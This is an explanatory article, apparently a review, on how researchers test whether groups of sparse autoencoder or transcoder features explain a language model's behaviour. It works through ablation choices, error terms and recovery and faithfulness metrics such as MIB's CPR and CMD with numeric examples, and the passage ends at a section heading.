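# Do groups of sparse features explain a model's behaviour? Recovery and faithfulness metrics

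## Sparse features and how they are switched on and off

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a score to every word that could come next. Researchers can inspect every number inside the network, but the numbers have no labels, and the field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what they do. One of its main methods breaks the network's activity into thousands of *features*. A feature is a direction in that activity, found by a training procedure, whose strength is zero on most inputs. Ideally it responds to one thing a person can name, such as Polish surnames. Researchers then claim that a small group of features produces some behaviour, such as using a plural verb after a plural subject. They test the claim by switching off everything outside the group and measuring how much of the behaviour remains, usually on a scale where 0 is the score with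 every feature off and 1 is the score with everything on.

A high score on that scale is easy to overinterpret because its meaning depends on what the features leave out, what "off" means, which behaviour the researcher scores and how the researcher picked the group.

### Activations, the residual stream and MLP layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers. Such a list, at whatever point in the network one looks, is an *activation*. A stack of layers then works on the lists. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's list separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions:

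stream after attention = stream before + attention output

stream after MLP = stream after attention + MLP output

The running total is the *residual stream*. Each part of the model reads the stream and adds to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of everything earlier parts added. Researchers can therefore remove or change a single contribution and leave the others as they were. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into *logits*, one raw score per token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities.

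The MLP expands its input into a longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to the width of the stream. The entries of the long list are the individual neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the long list ("MLP activations") from the compressed result ("MLP output"). This distinction matters when comparing features with neurons.

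A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons harder to use as the units to switch on and off. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. Some of the features' directions then have to overlap, so one neuron can contribute to several features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the topic.

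### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on recorded activations of the first. Its encoder reads an activation x and computes a strength f for every feature in the dictionary, turning negative values into zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction v by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant vector b, the bias. In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*:

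x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

The last item, ε, is the *error term*, the part of x that the dictionary fails to rebuild. Training reduces ε and also penalises the sum of the strengths, which keeps the number of active features small. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small open model with 70 million parameters. Their dictionaries had 64 times as many features as the activation had entries, and on attention outputs between 127 and 215 features were active on an average token, depending on the layer. The error terms accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance. Shi and colleagues describe later designs that control sparsity differently. One keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, and another learns a threshold for each feature. Both use the same form of equation.

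The error term is a vector with as many dimensions as the activation. Unlike a feature, which has a fixed direction and varies only in strength, it can point in a different direction on every input. It has no description in words, and it may account for part of the behaviour that the researcher wants the features to explain.

A *transcoder* has the same architecture as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input rather than to reproduce its own input. It therefore imitates a computation, and its purpose is to make it easier to trace how features affect each other across an MLP. An SAE feature before an MLP is connected to one after it through all of the MLP's neurons, and this connection changes from input to input. Dunefsky and colleagues show that with transcoders, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is the product of the earlier feature's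 strength on that input and a fixed number computed from the weights. This number describes the transcoder, however, and Shi and colleagues stress that it holds for the model only as far as the transcoder matches the MLP.

Two extensions matter later. A cross-layer transcoder reads the stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) introduced the transcoder adapter, which learns only the difference between the MLPs of a base model and those of a further-trained version. The adapter has much less to represent, and between 0.1 and 10 features per layer were active on an average token, compared with the 20 to 200 that the paper gives as typical for full reconstruction.

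### Splicing a dictionary into a running model

Training an SAE doesn't change the model, so to experiment with features, the researcher has to insert the SAE into the model's computation. The researcher runs the model up to the chosen point, takes the activation x, and computes the feature strengths and the error term. They then replace x with the sum of the strength-weighted features and the error term, and run the later layers.

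If the researcher keeps the error term, the sum equals x exactly and the model's output does not change, but the researcher can now alter each feature's strength separately. If the researcher drops the error term, the later layers receive only the features and the bias, and the model may already behave worse before any feature is switched off. Marks and colleagues drop the error term to evaluate their SAEs, measuring how much next-word prediction suffers. Dunefsky and colleagues do the same with a transcoder in place of the MLP.

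So "everything on" can mean the original model or a model rebuilt out of features. Some studies use the features but keep the error terms as well. Arora and colleagues, following Marks and colleagues, treat each error term as another unit that can enter the group if it matters enough. For transcoders, the error term is the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's, and studies of single prompts often record it and add it back as a constant. In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues generate text from the model with the adapters in place. This leaves no error term, but the behaviour under study belongs to the rebuilt model, so they had to check separately that the findings carry over to the original.

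### A small example

For example, an activation might have two entries and the dictionary three features, with directions v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (0.6, 0.8). On some input, the features have strengths 4, 1 and 5, the bias is (1, 0) and the error term is (−0.5, 0.5). The directions multiplied by their strengths add up to (7, 5). Adding the bias gives the SAE's reconstruction, (8, 5), and then adding the error term gives the true activation, (7.5, 5.5).

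If only feature 1 is left on, the input to the later layers depends on what happens to the error term and on the values that replace the strengths of features 2 and 3. Suppose these two features have average strengths of 2 and 0.5 over a dataset, and strengths of 0 and 2 on some other input.

| Features 2 and 3 | Error term kept | Error term dropped |
|---|---|---|
| left on (1 and 5) | (7.5, 5.5) | (8, 5) |
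| set to zero | (4.5, 0.5) | (5, 0) |
| set to their averages (2 and 0.5) | (4.8, 2.9) | (5.3, 2.4) |
| set to another input's values (0 and 2) | (5.7, 2.1) | (6.2, 1.6) |

A researcher could say that "only feature 1 is on" in six of these eight cells, but the later layers get a different input in each of the six. Feature 1 never acts alone, because the bias is always present. Setting feature 2 to its average raised it from 1 to 2.

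In a real experiment, researchers do this at every token position and often in many layers at once. The model usually recomputes the features inside the group from the altered stream, rather than keeping them at their old strengths. A feature in a late layer can therefore become inactive because something that fed it is off.

### Ways of switching a feature off

*Ablation* is the general word for switching a unit off. The table lists its common forms. Zero ablation sets the unit's strength to 0. Mean ablation uses an average over a dataset; Marks and colleagues take a separate average for each position in the sentence, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) reports averages over 20,000 samples. Resample ablation uses the value from another input drawn at random. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that mean ablation inserts one average value, whereas resample ablation should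 insert many different values in turn and average their effects. The results can differ because the later layers are nonlinear.

Zero is an odd choice for a neuron, whose usual value may be nowhere near it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that zeros can take a model far from its normal activity. For a single sparse feature the worry is smaller, because zero is its value on most inputs. It comes back when a researcher zeroes everything outside a small group, since ordinary text rarely leaves a dictionary that empty. Mean and resample ablation stay closer to normal, and they also delete less: only the information that varies across the dataset goes. If every sentence in the dataset calls for a verb, mean ablation leaves in place much of what makes the model predict a verb and removes what separates singular from plural. The choice can move a circuit's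 score a long way. (A *circuit* is a chosen subset of the model's units, sometimes with the connections between them.)

Many studies design the other input instead of choosing it at random. Marks and colleagues pair "The teacher" with "The teachers", so that the correct verb changes from "is" to "are". The original is the *clean* input and the altered one is the *corrupted* input, also called the "patch" or "counterfactual" input. To switch a feature off, researchers set it to the strength it has on the corrupted input. A feature that responds to "The" has the same strength on both inputs, so switching it off has no effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends corrupting a prompt by swapping words rather than adding random noise to the model's input, because a prompt with swapped words is still the kind of text the model normally handles.

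The swap can also be made in either direction, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that the two are not symmetric. Putting clean values into a corrupted run tests whether they are *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, while replacing them with corrupted values in a clean run tests whether they are *necessary* for it. If either of two features can produce the behaviour alone, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. Leaving only a group of features on is therefore a different test from switching only that group off.

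### Scoring the behaviour

The most common score for short prompts is the *logit difference*, which is the raw score for the right next word minus the raw score for a chosen wrong one. It equals the difference between the two log probabilities, so a logit difference of 2 means that the model rates the right word about 7.4 times as likely as the wrong one. The score is useful because effects inside the model tend to add up on this scale, whereas probabilities exaggerate changes near a threshold and hide them elsewhere. It can also reveal components that push towards the wrong answer. But it ignores the rest of the vocabulary, so it does not change if a third word becomes more likely and the log probabilities of both words fall by the same amount.

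*Cross-entropy loss* doesn't require choosing a wrong answer for comparison. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word, so it is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 1.39 if it was one quarter. Averaged over ordinary text, it measures general next-word prediction and is not very informative about any one behaviour. *KL divergence* compares the altered model with the original instead of with the text. It is the sum of p·log(p/q) over every possible next word, where p is the original model's probability for that word and q is the altered model's. It is 0 only if the two models' probabilities are identical. If the original model splits its probability 90 to 10 between two words and the altered model splits it 50 to 50, the KL divergence is about 0.37.

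Long answers require cruder measures. *Accuracy* is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Users care about it, but each answer is scored only as right or wrong, so accuracy can stay the same despite a large internal change or jump after a small one. Another measure is how often a word appears in the generated text. Hu and colleagues count "wait" per 1,000 tokens as a stand-in for hesitation in a reasoning model, which writes out long working before its answer.

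### Picking the group

Researchers can test directly whether a feature matters by ablating it and running the model again. This is too slow for tens of thousands of features per layer, so they estimate the effects instead. *Attribution patching* multiplies the change in a feature's strength between the clean and the corrupted input by the gradient, which is the slope of the score with respect to that strength. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for every feature.

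The slope at a single point can give a wrong estimate. Suppose the score rises one for one with a feature's strength up to 1 and is flat after that, and the feature is at 5 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Swapping in the corrupted value lowers the score by 1, but the slope at 5 is zero, so the estimate is zero. *Integrated gradients* averages the slope between the two values. Here the slope is 1 for a fifth of the way, so the average is 0.2, and multiplying it by the change of −5 gives the correct −1. Marks and colleagues use ten steps because they found that plain attribution patching underestimates effects in the earliest parts of their model.

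*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) describes *relevance patching*, which keeps the change in strength but replaces the gradient with a steadier coefficient. To compute this coefficient, the method treats some nonlinear parts of the network, such as the attention weights, as constants during the single backward pass. *RelP* compares the estimates with real interventions on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, an older open model, the correlation was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The researcher then keeps every feature whose estimate is above a threshold, and changing the threshold gives groups of different sizes.

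Learning a mask avoids the need to estimate each feature's effect separately. Each feature's strength is multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts these multipliers to preserve the behaviour with as few features on as possible, and rounding then turns each feature fully on or off. This method can account for features that substitute for each other, which one-at-a-time scores miss, but it optimises the same quantity later used to test the result. Shi and colleagues describe a broadly similar method that learns masks over pieces of a model's weights.

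People can also choose features by meaning, which they judge from the texts on which a feature is strongest and the words it promotes. Marks and colleagues went through 67 features behind a profession classifier and judged 55 irrelevant to the task, many because they tracked gender. Hu and colleagues first studied a few individual predictions of "wait" and then wrote two rules to find similar features among all 229,000. One rule selected the 4,812 features with "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among their ten most promoted tokens. The other selected the 811 features that respond almost only at fixed formatting positions in the prompt.

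However a group of features is found, it needs to be tested on new data. A search over tens of thousands of candidates on a few hundred sentences will find some features that matter only for the words in those sentences, and a test on the same sentences would count them as part of the explanation. Arora and colleagues pick their units on 300 pairs and test on 40 others. Marks and colleagues scored their circuits only from layer 2 upwards, because the early layers of their model mostly handle specific tokens and the test sentences did not always contain the tokens in the sentences used to find the circuits.

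## The recovery ratio and its arithmetic

Three measurements turn a group of features into a score. The researcher runs the test prompts with every candidate unit on, with every candidate unit off, and with only the group S on. If m is the behaviour score averaged over the prompts, usually the logit difference, the *recovery ratio* is

R(S) = (m(S) − m(all off)) / (m(all on) − m(all off))

The denominator is how far all the candidate units together move the score, and the numerator is how far the group alone moves it. R can be less than 0 or greater than 1. Circuit papers usually call R *faithfulness*.

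*Complement recovery* is the same ratio with the group off and everything else on:

R(all but S) = (m(all but S) − m(all off)) / (m(all on) − m(all off))

Its ideal value is 0, because a group that contains the whole mechanism should leave nothing behind that can produce the behaviour.

The two numbers add up to 1, as shares of a whole would, only if the effects of the units are additive. Suppose a behaviour depends on two features, A and B, and the researcher's group contains only A.

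| How A and B work together | Recovery ratio of A | Complement recovery of A |
|---|---|---|
| each contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| the behaviour needs both | 0 | 0 |
| either is enough | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a behaviour depends on two features, A and B, and a researcher computes the recovery ratio for A alone. If either feature is enough to produce the behaviour, A looks like the whole explanation, and the researcher has to measure the complement (every feature except A) to find out that B is also enough. If the behaviour needs both features, A scores 0 even though the behaviour disappears without it.

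### The name-completion circuit

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of a layer. It examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and the logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the average logit difference was 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time. The study identified a circuit of 26 heads for this task. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

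To switch a head off, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average output over sentences that used the same template but contained three unrelated names. The averaged output still carries the information that there is a name at some position, but not which name occurs twice. They left the MLPs on except in some initial tests. "All off" in their study therefore means that the heads are averaged and the MLPs still work, whereas in a study that also ablates MLP features, those features would be off too.

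A circuit can be judged on three criteria. It is *faithful* if it performs the task as well as the whole model, *complete* if it contains all the units that the model uses for the task, and *minimal* if it contains no irrelevant ones. Testing faithfulness takes one comparison, but testing completeness and minimality requires a search over many smaller circuits (*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, 2024). To test completeness, the researcher removes the same units from the circuit and from the full model and checks that the two still behave alike. If the circuit lacks a unit that the model can use as a backup, some removal should make them behave differently. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) object that this test takes a lot of computation and that nobody knows which removals are sensible to try.

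Complement recovery is one case of the completeness test, in which the researcher removes all of the circuit's components from both the circuit and the full model. This turns the circuit into the all-off model and the full model into the complement. If these two behave alike, complement recovery is 0. Many papers now call this number completeness, although it is much weaker evidence than the full test.

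The name-completion circuit shows why the distinction matters. Wang and colleagues found "backup" name movers, which copy the right name only if the regular name movers are turned off. A circuit without the backups can be faithful, since they do little in the intact model, but the rest of the model may still do the task when that circuit is removed. Their 26-head circuit did better than a simpler circuit that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest of their tests.

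Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the difference between the model's score and the circuit's. Such differences are hard to compare across tasks, because a gap of 0.5 is small for a model that scores 3.56 but large for one that scores 0.6. Hanna and colleagues use a ratio instead, since their six tasks use measures with different ranges. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), *MIB*, takes its ratio from Marks and colleagues because that ratio gives the values 0 and 1 a meaning.

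### Causal scrubbing and the position of zero

The other ancestor of the ratio uses loss. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues published in 2022, starts from the idea that an explanation of a model implies which activations don't matter. If the explanation is right, a researcher can swap those activations for the values they take on other inputs and the behaviour will survive. The measure of survival is the percentage of loss recovered:

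% loss recovered = 100 × (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

The scrubbed loss is the model's loss after the swaps. To compute the shuffled loss, the researcher randomly pairs the model's outputs with labels from other examples. Researchers usually grade feature dictionaries with the same ratio, using the whole dictionary in place of the explanation. This use is covered in a later section.

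Setting 0 per cent at the shuffled loss is odd, because a confident model given random labels does worse than a model that knows nothing. Suppose a yes-or-no task has equally many of each answer, and a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99. Its loss is 0.01. With shuffled labels it is right half the time and badly wrong the other half, so its loss is about 2.31. Always giving each answer a probability of 0.5 would produce a loss of 0.69 and a score of (2.31 − 0.69) / (2.31 − 0.01), or 70 per cent. Redwood chose the shuffled baseline deliberately, because the aim was to explain the model's guesses, including its confidence. But an appendix to *Causal scrubbing* warns that the percentage can be negative or exceed 100 and is "not very meaningful as a fraction". It treats the percentage as an aid to comparing losses, with values nearer 100 indicating a better match to the model.

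The zero point also varies in circuit studies. Hanna and colleagues corrupt the name-completion sentences by changing the second "John" to a third name, which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely with everything off. A score of 0.5 then means about half the original logit difference. For subject–verb agreement, they change "keys" to "key", which makes the wrong verb more likely with everything off. If the logit difference between the right and wrong verbs is 3 originally and −3 with everything off, a group that makes the two verbs equally likely has a difference of 0 and scores 3/6 = 0.5. Marks and colleagues set their zero at the mean-ablated model, which they describe as having information about the task but not about the specific input.

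Even with a fixed baseline, the method of switching units off can determine whether a backup takes over. *Causal scrubbing* gives a toy example, which it describes as somewhat unrealistic, of a model that normally uses modules M1 and M2 but has learned to use M3 when M2 outputs zero. If the researcher sets M2 to zero, M3 takes over and M2 looks unimportant. If they instead give M2 a value from another input, M3 stays inactive and performance drops. The complement of M2 therefore has high recovery in the first experiment and low recovery in the second.

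### One group, two scores

For sparse features, the top of the scale is as ambiguous as the bottom, because "all on" may mean the original model or a model rebuilt from features. Suppose the logit difference is 0.4 with everything off, 3.4 in the original model, and 2.5 with all features on but no error terms. With only the researcher's group of features on, and again no error terms, it is 1.9.

Against the original model, the group scores (1.9 − 0.4) / (3.4 − 0.4) = 0.50.

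Against the rebuilt model, it scores (1.9 − 0.4) / (2.5 − 0.4) = 0.71.

Both scores use the same run, which produced the 1.9. They differ only because the dictionary itself recovers (2.5 − 0.4) / (3.4 − 0.4) = 0.70 of the original behaviour, and 0.70 × 0.71 = 0.50. A poor dictionary can therefore produce excellent scores against the rebuilt model. If the rebuilt model reached only 2.0, the same 1.9 would give a score of 0.94.

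Both denominators are valid. The score of 0.71 measures how much of the features' combined effect comes from this group. The claim that a group explains *the model's* behaviour requires the score of 0.50, or both factors.

### Leaving the error terms on

Many studies avoid the choice by keeping the error terms on throughout, so that "all on" is exactly the original model. This changes what counts as the group's contribution. Suppose the logit difference is 1.3 with only the error terms on, and all the effects in the example are additive.

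| What is on | Logit difference | Recovery against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.4 | 0 |
| error terms only | 1.3 | 0.30 |
| the group only | 1.9 | 0.50 |
| all features | 2.5 | 0.70 |
| the group and the error terms | 2.8 | 0.80 |
| all features and the error terms | 3.4 | 1 |

A paper that reports "our group recovers 80 per cent" from the second-last row would describe the run correctly but mislead readers about the group, because the error terms produce 0.30 of that 0.80 without any features. A researcher who keeps the error terms on therefore has to score them alone as well. If they had scored 0.75 alone, the group would have added only 0.05, but the reported score would still have been 0.80.

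Redefining "all off" as all features off and error terms on removes the free credit by raising the bottom of the scale. The score is then (2.8 − 1.3) / (3.4 − 1.3), which is 0.71 again. It matches the earlier figure only because the effects in this example add, which they may not do in a real network. If the group and the error terms together gave 3.1 instead of 2.8, they would recover 0.90 on the original scale, although separately they recover 0.50 and 0.30. The remaining 0.10 depends on both being present, so subtraction can't assign it to the features.

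Error terms have the opposite effect on the complement. With the group off and everything else on, the logit difference in this example is 1.9, so complement recovery is 0.50. If the researcher also turns off the error terms, the logit difference falls to 1.0 and complement recovery to 0.20, which makes the group look better. A demanding test therefore leaves the error terms off when scoring the group and on when scoring its complement. Marks and colleagues plot their circuits' recovery with and without error terms because an error term is a whole vector, so it isn't fair to count it as one unit beside a single neuron.

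### How the ratio misleads

R is very sensitive to small changes in the logit difference when the two baselines are close together, because their difference is the denominator. On a prompt where the logit difference is 0.4 with everything off and 0.5 with everything on, a group that gives 0.9 scores 0.5/0.1 = 5, and one that gives 0.3 scores −1. The two groups' logit differences are 0.6 apart, which would have changed R by 0.2 in the earlier example but changes it by 6 here. If the all-on score is lower than the all-off score, a lower logit difference gives a higher R. With 0.4 for all off and 0.2 for all on, a group that reduces the logit difference to 0 scores 2.

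This happens if the model can't do the task, or if the ablation leaves the answer largely intact. Researchers usually deal with it by filtering. In one task, Hanna and colleagues dropped prompts on which GPT-2 small favoured the right answers by less than 0.1 in probability. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used only model-task pairs with at least 75 per cent accuracy. Such filtering is reasonable, but the results then cover only behaviour that the model performs well.

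Averaging is another source of disagreement. A researcher can average the logit differences over all prompts and divide once, as Marks and colleagues do, or compute a ratio for each prompt and average those. Here are three prompts, the last of them the one from above:

| Prompt | All off | All on | Group on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 5.0 |

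The average of the ratios is 2.0, and the ratio of the averages is 5.95/6.6, or 0.90. Without prompt 3 they are 0.50 and 0.84, so a single prompt with almost no effect to recover changes the average of the ratios by 1.5.

The ratio of averages is more stable because it is a weighted average of the individual ratios, with each prompt's denominator as its weight. Prompt 3 has a weight of 0.1 and prompt 1 a weight of 6. This weighting is also a weakness, because prompt 2, on which the group nearly fails, hardly affects the score. A group that works only where the model is very confident can therefore get a high score.

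Errors on different prompts can cancel out in either kind of average. Suppose two prompts both have an all-off score of 0 and an all-on score of 3. If the group scores 6 on one and 0 on the other, its average score is 3 and its recovery ratio is 1 whichever way the researcher averages, even though the group doubles the model's preference on one prompt and shows none on the other. Averaging each prompt's *distance* from a ratio of 1 gives 1.0, whereas a group that reproduced the model's score on every prompt would get 0. KL divergence would also reveal the problem, because it is never negative and so errors on different prompts can't offset each other.

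One team in the competition that Arad and colleagues describe found that a connection's estimated effect could be positive on some samples of a task and negative on others. The team re-estimated the effects on many resamples of the data and discarded connections whose sign was unstable.

Scores above 1 have a more systematic cause. Models contain units that work against the right answer. In the name-completion study, two heads attended to the right name and then lowered its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that such heads make the model less confident, to avoid a large loss when it is wrong. Suppose that in the invented example the supporting features alone would bring the logit difference to 4.6, and opposing features reduce it to 3.4. A group with all of the supporting features and none of the opposing ones scores (4.6 − 0.4) / 3.0 = 1.4. The group scores above 1 because it is missing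 part of the mechanism, and adding the opposing features would lower the score to 1. The next two sections report real scores above 1.

The same problem can go unnoticed when the score is below 1. A group with only two-thirds of the supporting features might give 3.2 and score 0.93, which most readers would take for a nearly complete account. On a task where the model has to name a word's category, Hanna and colleagues found a fully faithful circuit with a gradient method, while circuits based on direct interventions were not fully faithful. They warn that the gradient-based circuit may have left out important heads with a negative effect.

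Scores can also be negative. A group that contains the opposing units but not the ones they oppose can make the model perform worse than it does with everything off. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests GPT-2 on several variants of the name-completion task, and a circuit found on sentences with three people had a faithfulness of −0.85 on sentences of the same kind.

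### Scoring a method over many sizes

A recovery ratio belongs to one group of one size, and the size depends on a threshold that the researcher chose. Mueller and colleagues wanted to compare methods for *finding* circuits without letting the threshold decide the winner. MIB therefore asks each method for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections up to all of them. It computes R for each and summarises the resulting curve in two numbers. If k is the share of connections that are on:

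CPR = area under R(k), from k = 0 to k = 1

CMD = area between R(k) and the horizontal line at 1

The names stand for *integrated circuit performance ratio* and *integrated circuit-model distance*. Higher is better for CPR, and 0 is best for CMD. MIB approximates both areas with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. The method works the same way on a short invented curve that passes 1:

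| Share of units on | R | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

Each strip's area is its width times the average of its two heights.

CPR = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.07

CMD = 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25

The curve falls short of 1 by an area of 0.09 and overshoots it by an area of 0.16. CMD is the sum of the two areas, 0.25, while CPR is 1 − 0.09 + 0.16 = 1.07. If the curve had stayed at 1 after reaching it, CMD would have been 0.09 and CPR 0.91. The overshoot therefore improves the method's CPR but worsens its CMD. The method's CPR is even higher than the score of 1 that an ideal method would get if its smallest circuit already reproduced the model exactly.

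Published scores show the same split. On name completion in GPT-2, a method that learns a mask to preserve the model's behaviour has a CMD of 0.03 and a CPR of 0.97, about as close to the original model as these measures can register. A method based on integrated gradients has the same CMD but a CPR of 1.85. Mueller and colleagues find the mask method's lower CPR unsurprising, because it optimises for preserving behaviour rather than finding helpful components.

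The CPR of 1.85 and the CMD of 0.03 in that second pair come from different circuits. For CPR, the benchmark ranks connections by their signed effect, which puts helpful ones first and harmful ones last. For CMD, it ranks them by the size of the effect and ignores the sign. The same circuits couldn't produce both scores, because a curve with an area of 1.85 under it must overshoot the line at 1 by at least 0.85, and its CMD would be at least that large. The scores therefore don't describe a single circuit that is both 85 per cent "better" than the model and nearly identical to it.

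Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, object that CMD penalises a method for correctly finding a component with a strong negative effect. Ranking by size puts that component into the circuit early, which lowers R and raises CMD. Their own method has the best average CPR, 2.13 against 1.56 for the nearest rival they tested on every task, while on CMD it is only about level with integrated gradients. The objection therefore favours their method, but that doesn't make it wrong.

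The strength of this objection depends on which component is largest. Suppose three components have effects of −5, +4 and +4, which sum to 3, and the all-off score is 0. A method that ranks them correctly by size gets circuits with scores of −5, −1 and 3, so R is −1.67, −0.33 and 1. A method that wrongly treats the negative component as unimportant adds it last and gets R values of 1.33, 2.67 and 1. The average distance from 1 is 1.33 for the correct ranking and 0.67 for the wrong one, as Edin and colleagues would predict. With effects of +4, −3 and +2, however, the correct ranking gives 1.33, 0.33 and 1, while adding the negative component last gives 1.33, 2 and 1. The correct ranking is then closer to 1 on average, at 0.33 against 0.44. CMD therefore penalises finding a negative component mainly when the components it counteracts are added later.

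Mueller and colleagues keep both measures because they think "faithfulness" has been used for two separate aims. Some researchers want to find the components that help the model do a task, and CPR ranks methods by that. CMD is meant for researchers who want to explain the whole algorithm, perhaps for an unwanted behaviour, and so need to find everything that strengthens or weakens that behaviour. CMD is more relevant to the claim that a group of features *explains* what a model does, since a group that doubles the model's preference has not reproduced its behaviour. The objection is still a reason to look at the curve itself before concluding that a method with a poor CMD found the wrong components.

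Another reason is that the two areas give a lot of weight to very large circuits. The trapezoidal rule uses a single strip for the range from half of the connections to all of them, which is half of the horizontal axis. A method whose circuits recover nothing at any size up to one half still gets R = 1 when every connection is included, and that strip alone gives it a CPR of 0.25 and leaves it with a CMD of 0.75. Random circuits score between 0.25 and 0.32 on CPR and between 0.68 and 0.75 on CMD. A CPR of 0.25 is therefore roughly the floor and doesn't mean that the method recovers a quarter of the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits with 1 to 2 per cent of a model's connections, because people can hope to interpret circuits of that size. In MIB's sum, all the circuits of up to 2 per cent together carry about 3 per cent of the weight.

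## Feature circuits tested on next-word predictions

Marks and colleagues set the pattern for scoring feature circuits with a study of subject–verb agreement. Their sentences stop just before a verb, and the score is how strongly the model favours the correct form over the incorrect one. They used four types of sentence:

| Sentence type | Example | Verb forms compared |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is, are |
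| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes, like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | do, does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has, have |

A model that always matched the verb to the nearest noun would get the simple sentences right but fail on "The athlete that the managers like", where the subject is singular and the nearest noun is plural.

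Each sentence has a partner that differs only in whether its subject is singular or plural. Marks and colleagues kept the features and error terms whose estimated effects were above a threshold, which they call *nodes*. A feature that matters at two positions in the sentence counts as two nodes. They used mean ablation to score the circuits on new sentences. Because the error terms are also nodes, the all-on model in this study is the original model.

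### How many nodes recover the behaviour

In Pythia-70M, circuits of fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's preference for the correct verb. When Marks and colleagues applied the same method to neurons, they needed about 1,500 to recover half of it. "Neuron" here means any single entry of an activation, including entries of the residual stream. Their 2025 version adds Gemma-2-2B, a larger open model from Google, where the counts were about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. Arora and colleagues have since found that neurons can match features.

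Feature circuits need few nodes partly because they include error terms. An activation in Pythia-70M has 512 entries, so one error node can carry as much as 512 neurons at the same place. When Marks and colleagues removed the attention and MLP error terms from their circuits, performance fell moderately. Also removing the residual stream error terms severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest score any circuit could reach.

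Reconstruction errors matter more in the residual stream because later layers take all their input from it. When Marks and colleagues replaced a single residual-stream activation with its reconstruction, the next-word loss rose by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer. Replacing a single attention output raised the loss by at most 0.05. A circuit without error terms relies on several such reconstructions in a row, so its score depends on the quality of the dictionaries as well as on the choice of features.

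The result also depends on how the researcher ranks the candidates. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the agreement test with relevance patching in place of integrated gradients. Their neuron circuits recovered more of the behaviour, and so did their feature circuits without attention and MLP error terms. The original comparison may therefore have included some of its 1,500 neurons because integrated gradients ranked neurons badly.

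Because the test sentences contain new words, the scores start at layer 2 of Pythia-70M's six layers, which leaves out the first third of the circuit. The full model does the earlier processing, and the circuit starts from its output. The scores therefore measure whether the later nodes are enough once the model has identified the words, but don't test the explanation of the early layers.

In the test of complement recovery, ablating only a few nodes from the feature circuits removed the model's ability to choose the right verb, even with all the error terms left on, which makes the test more demanding. The same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B. Nothing outside those few features could therefore take over their role, unlike in GPT-2 small, which has backup name movers.

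This is good evidence that the features matter, but weak evidence that the circuit is complete, because removing a single necessary step brings complement recovery to 0. In Pythia-70M, removing a few nodes destroyed the behaviour, but reproducing most of it took several dozen. A circuit's complement can therefore have a recovery of 0 even when the circuit is missing most of the mechanism.

### The circuits that people read

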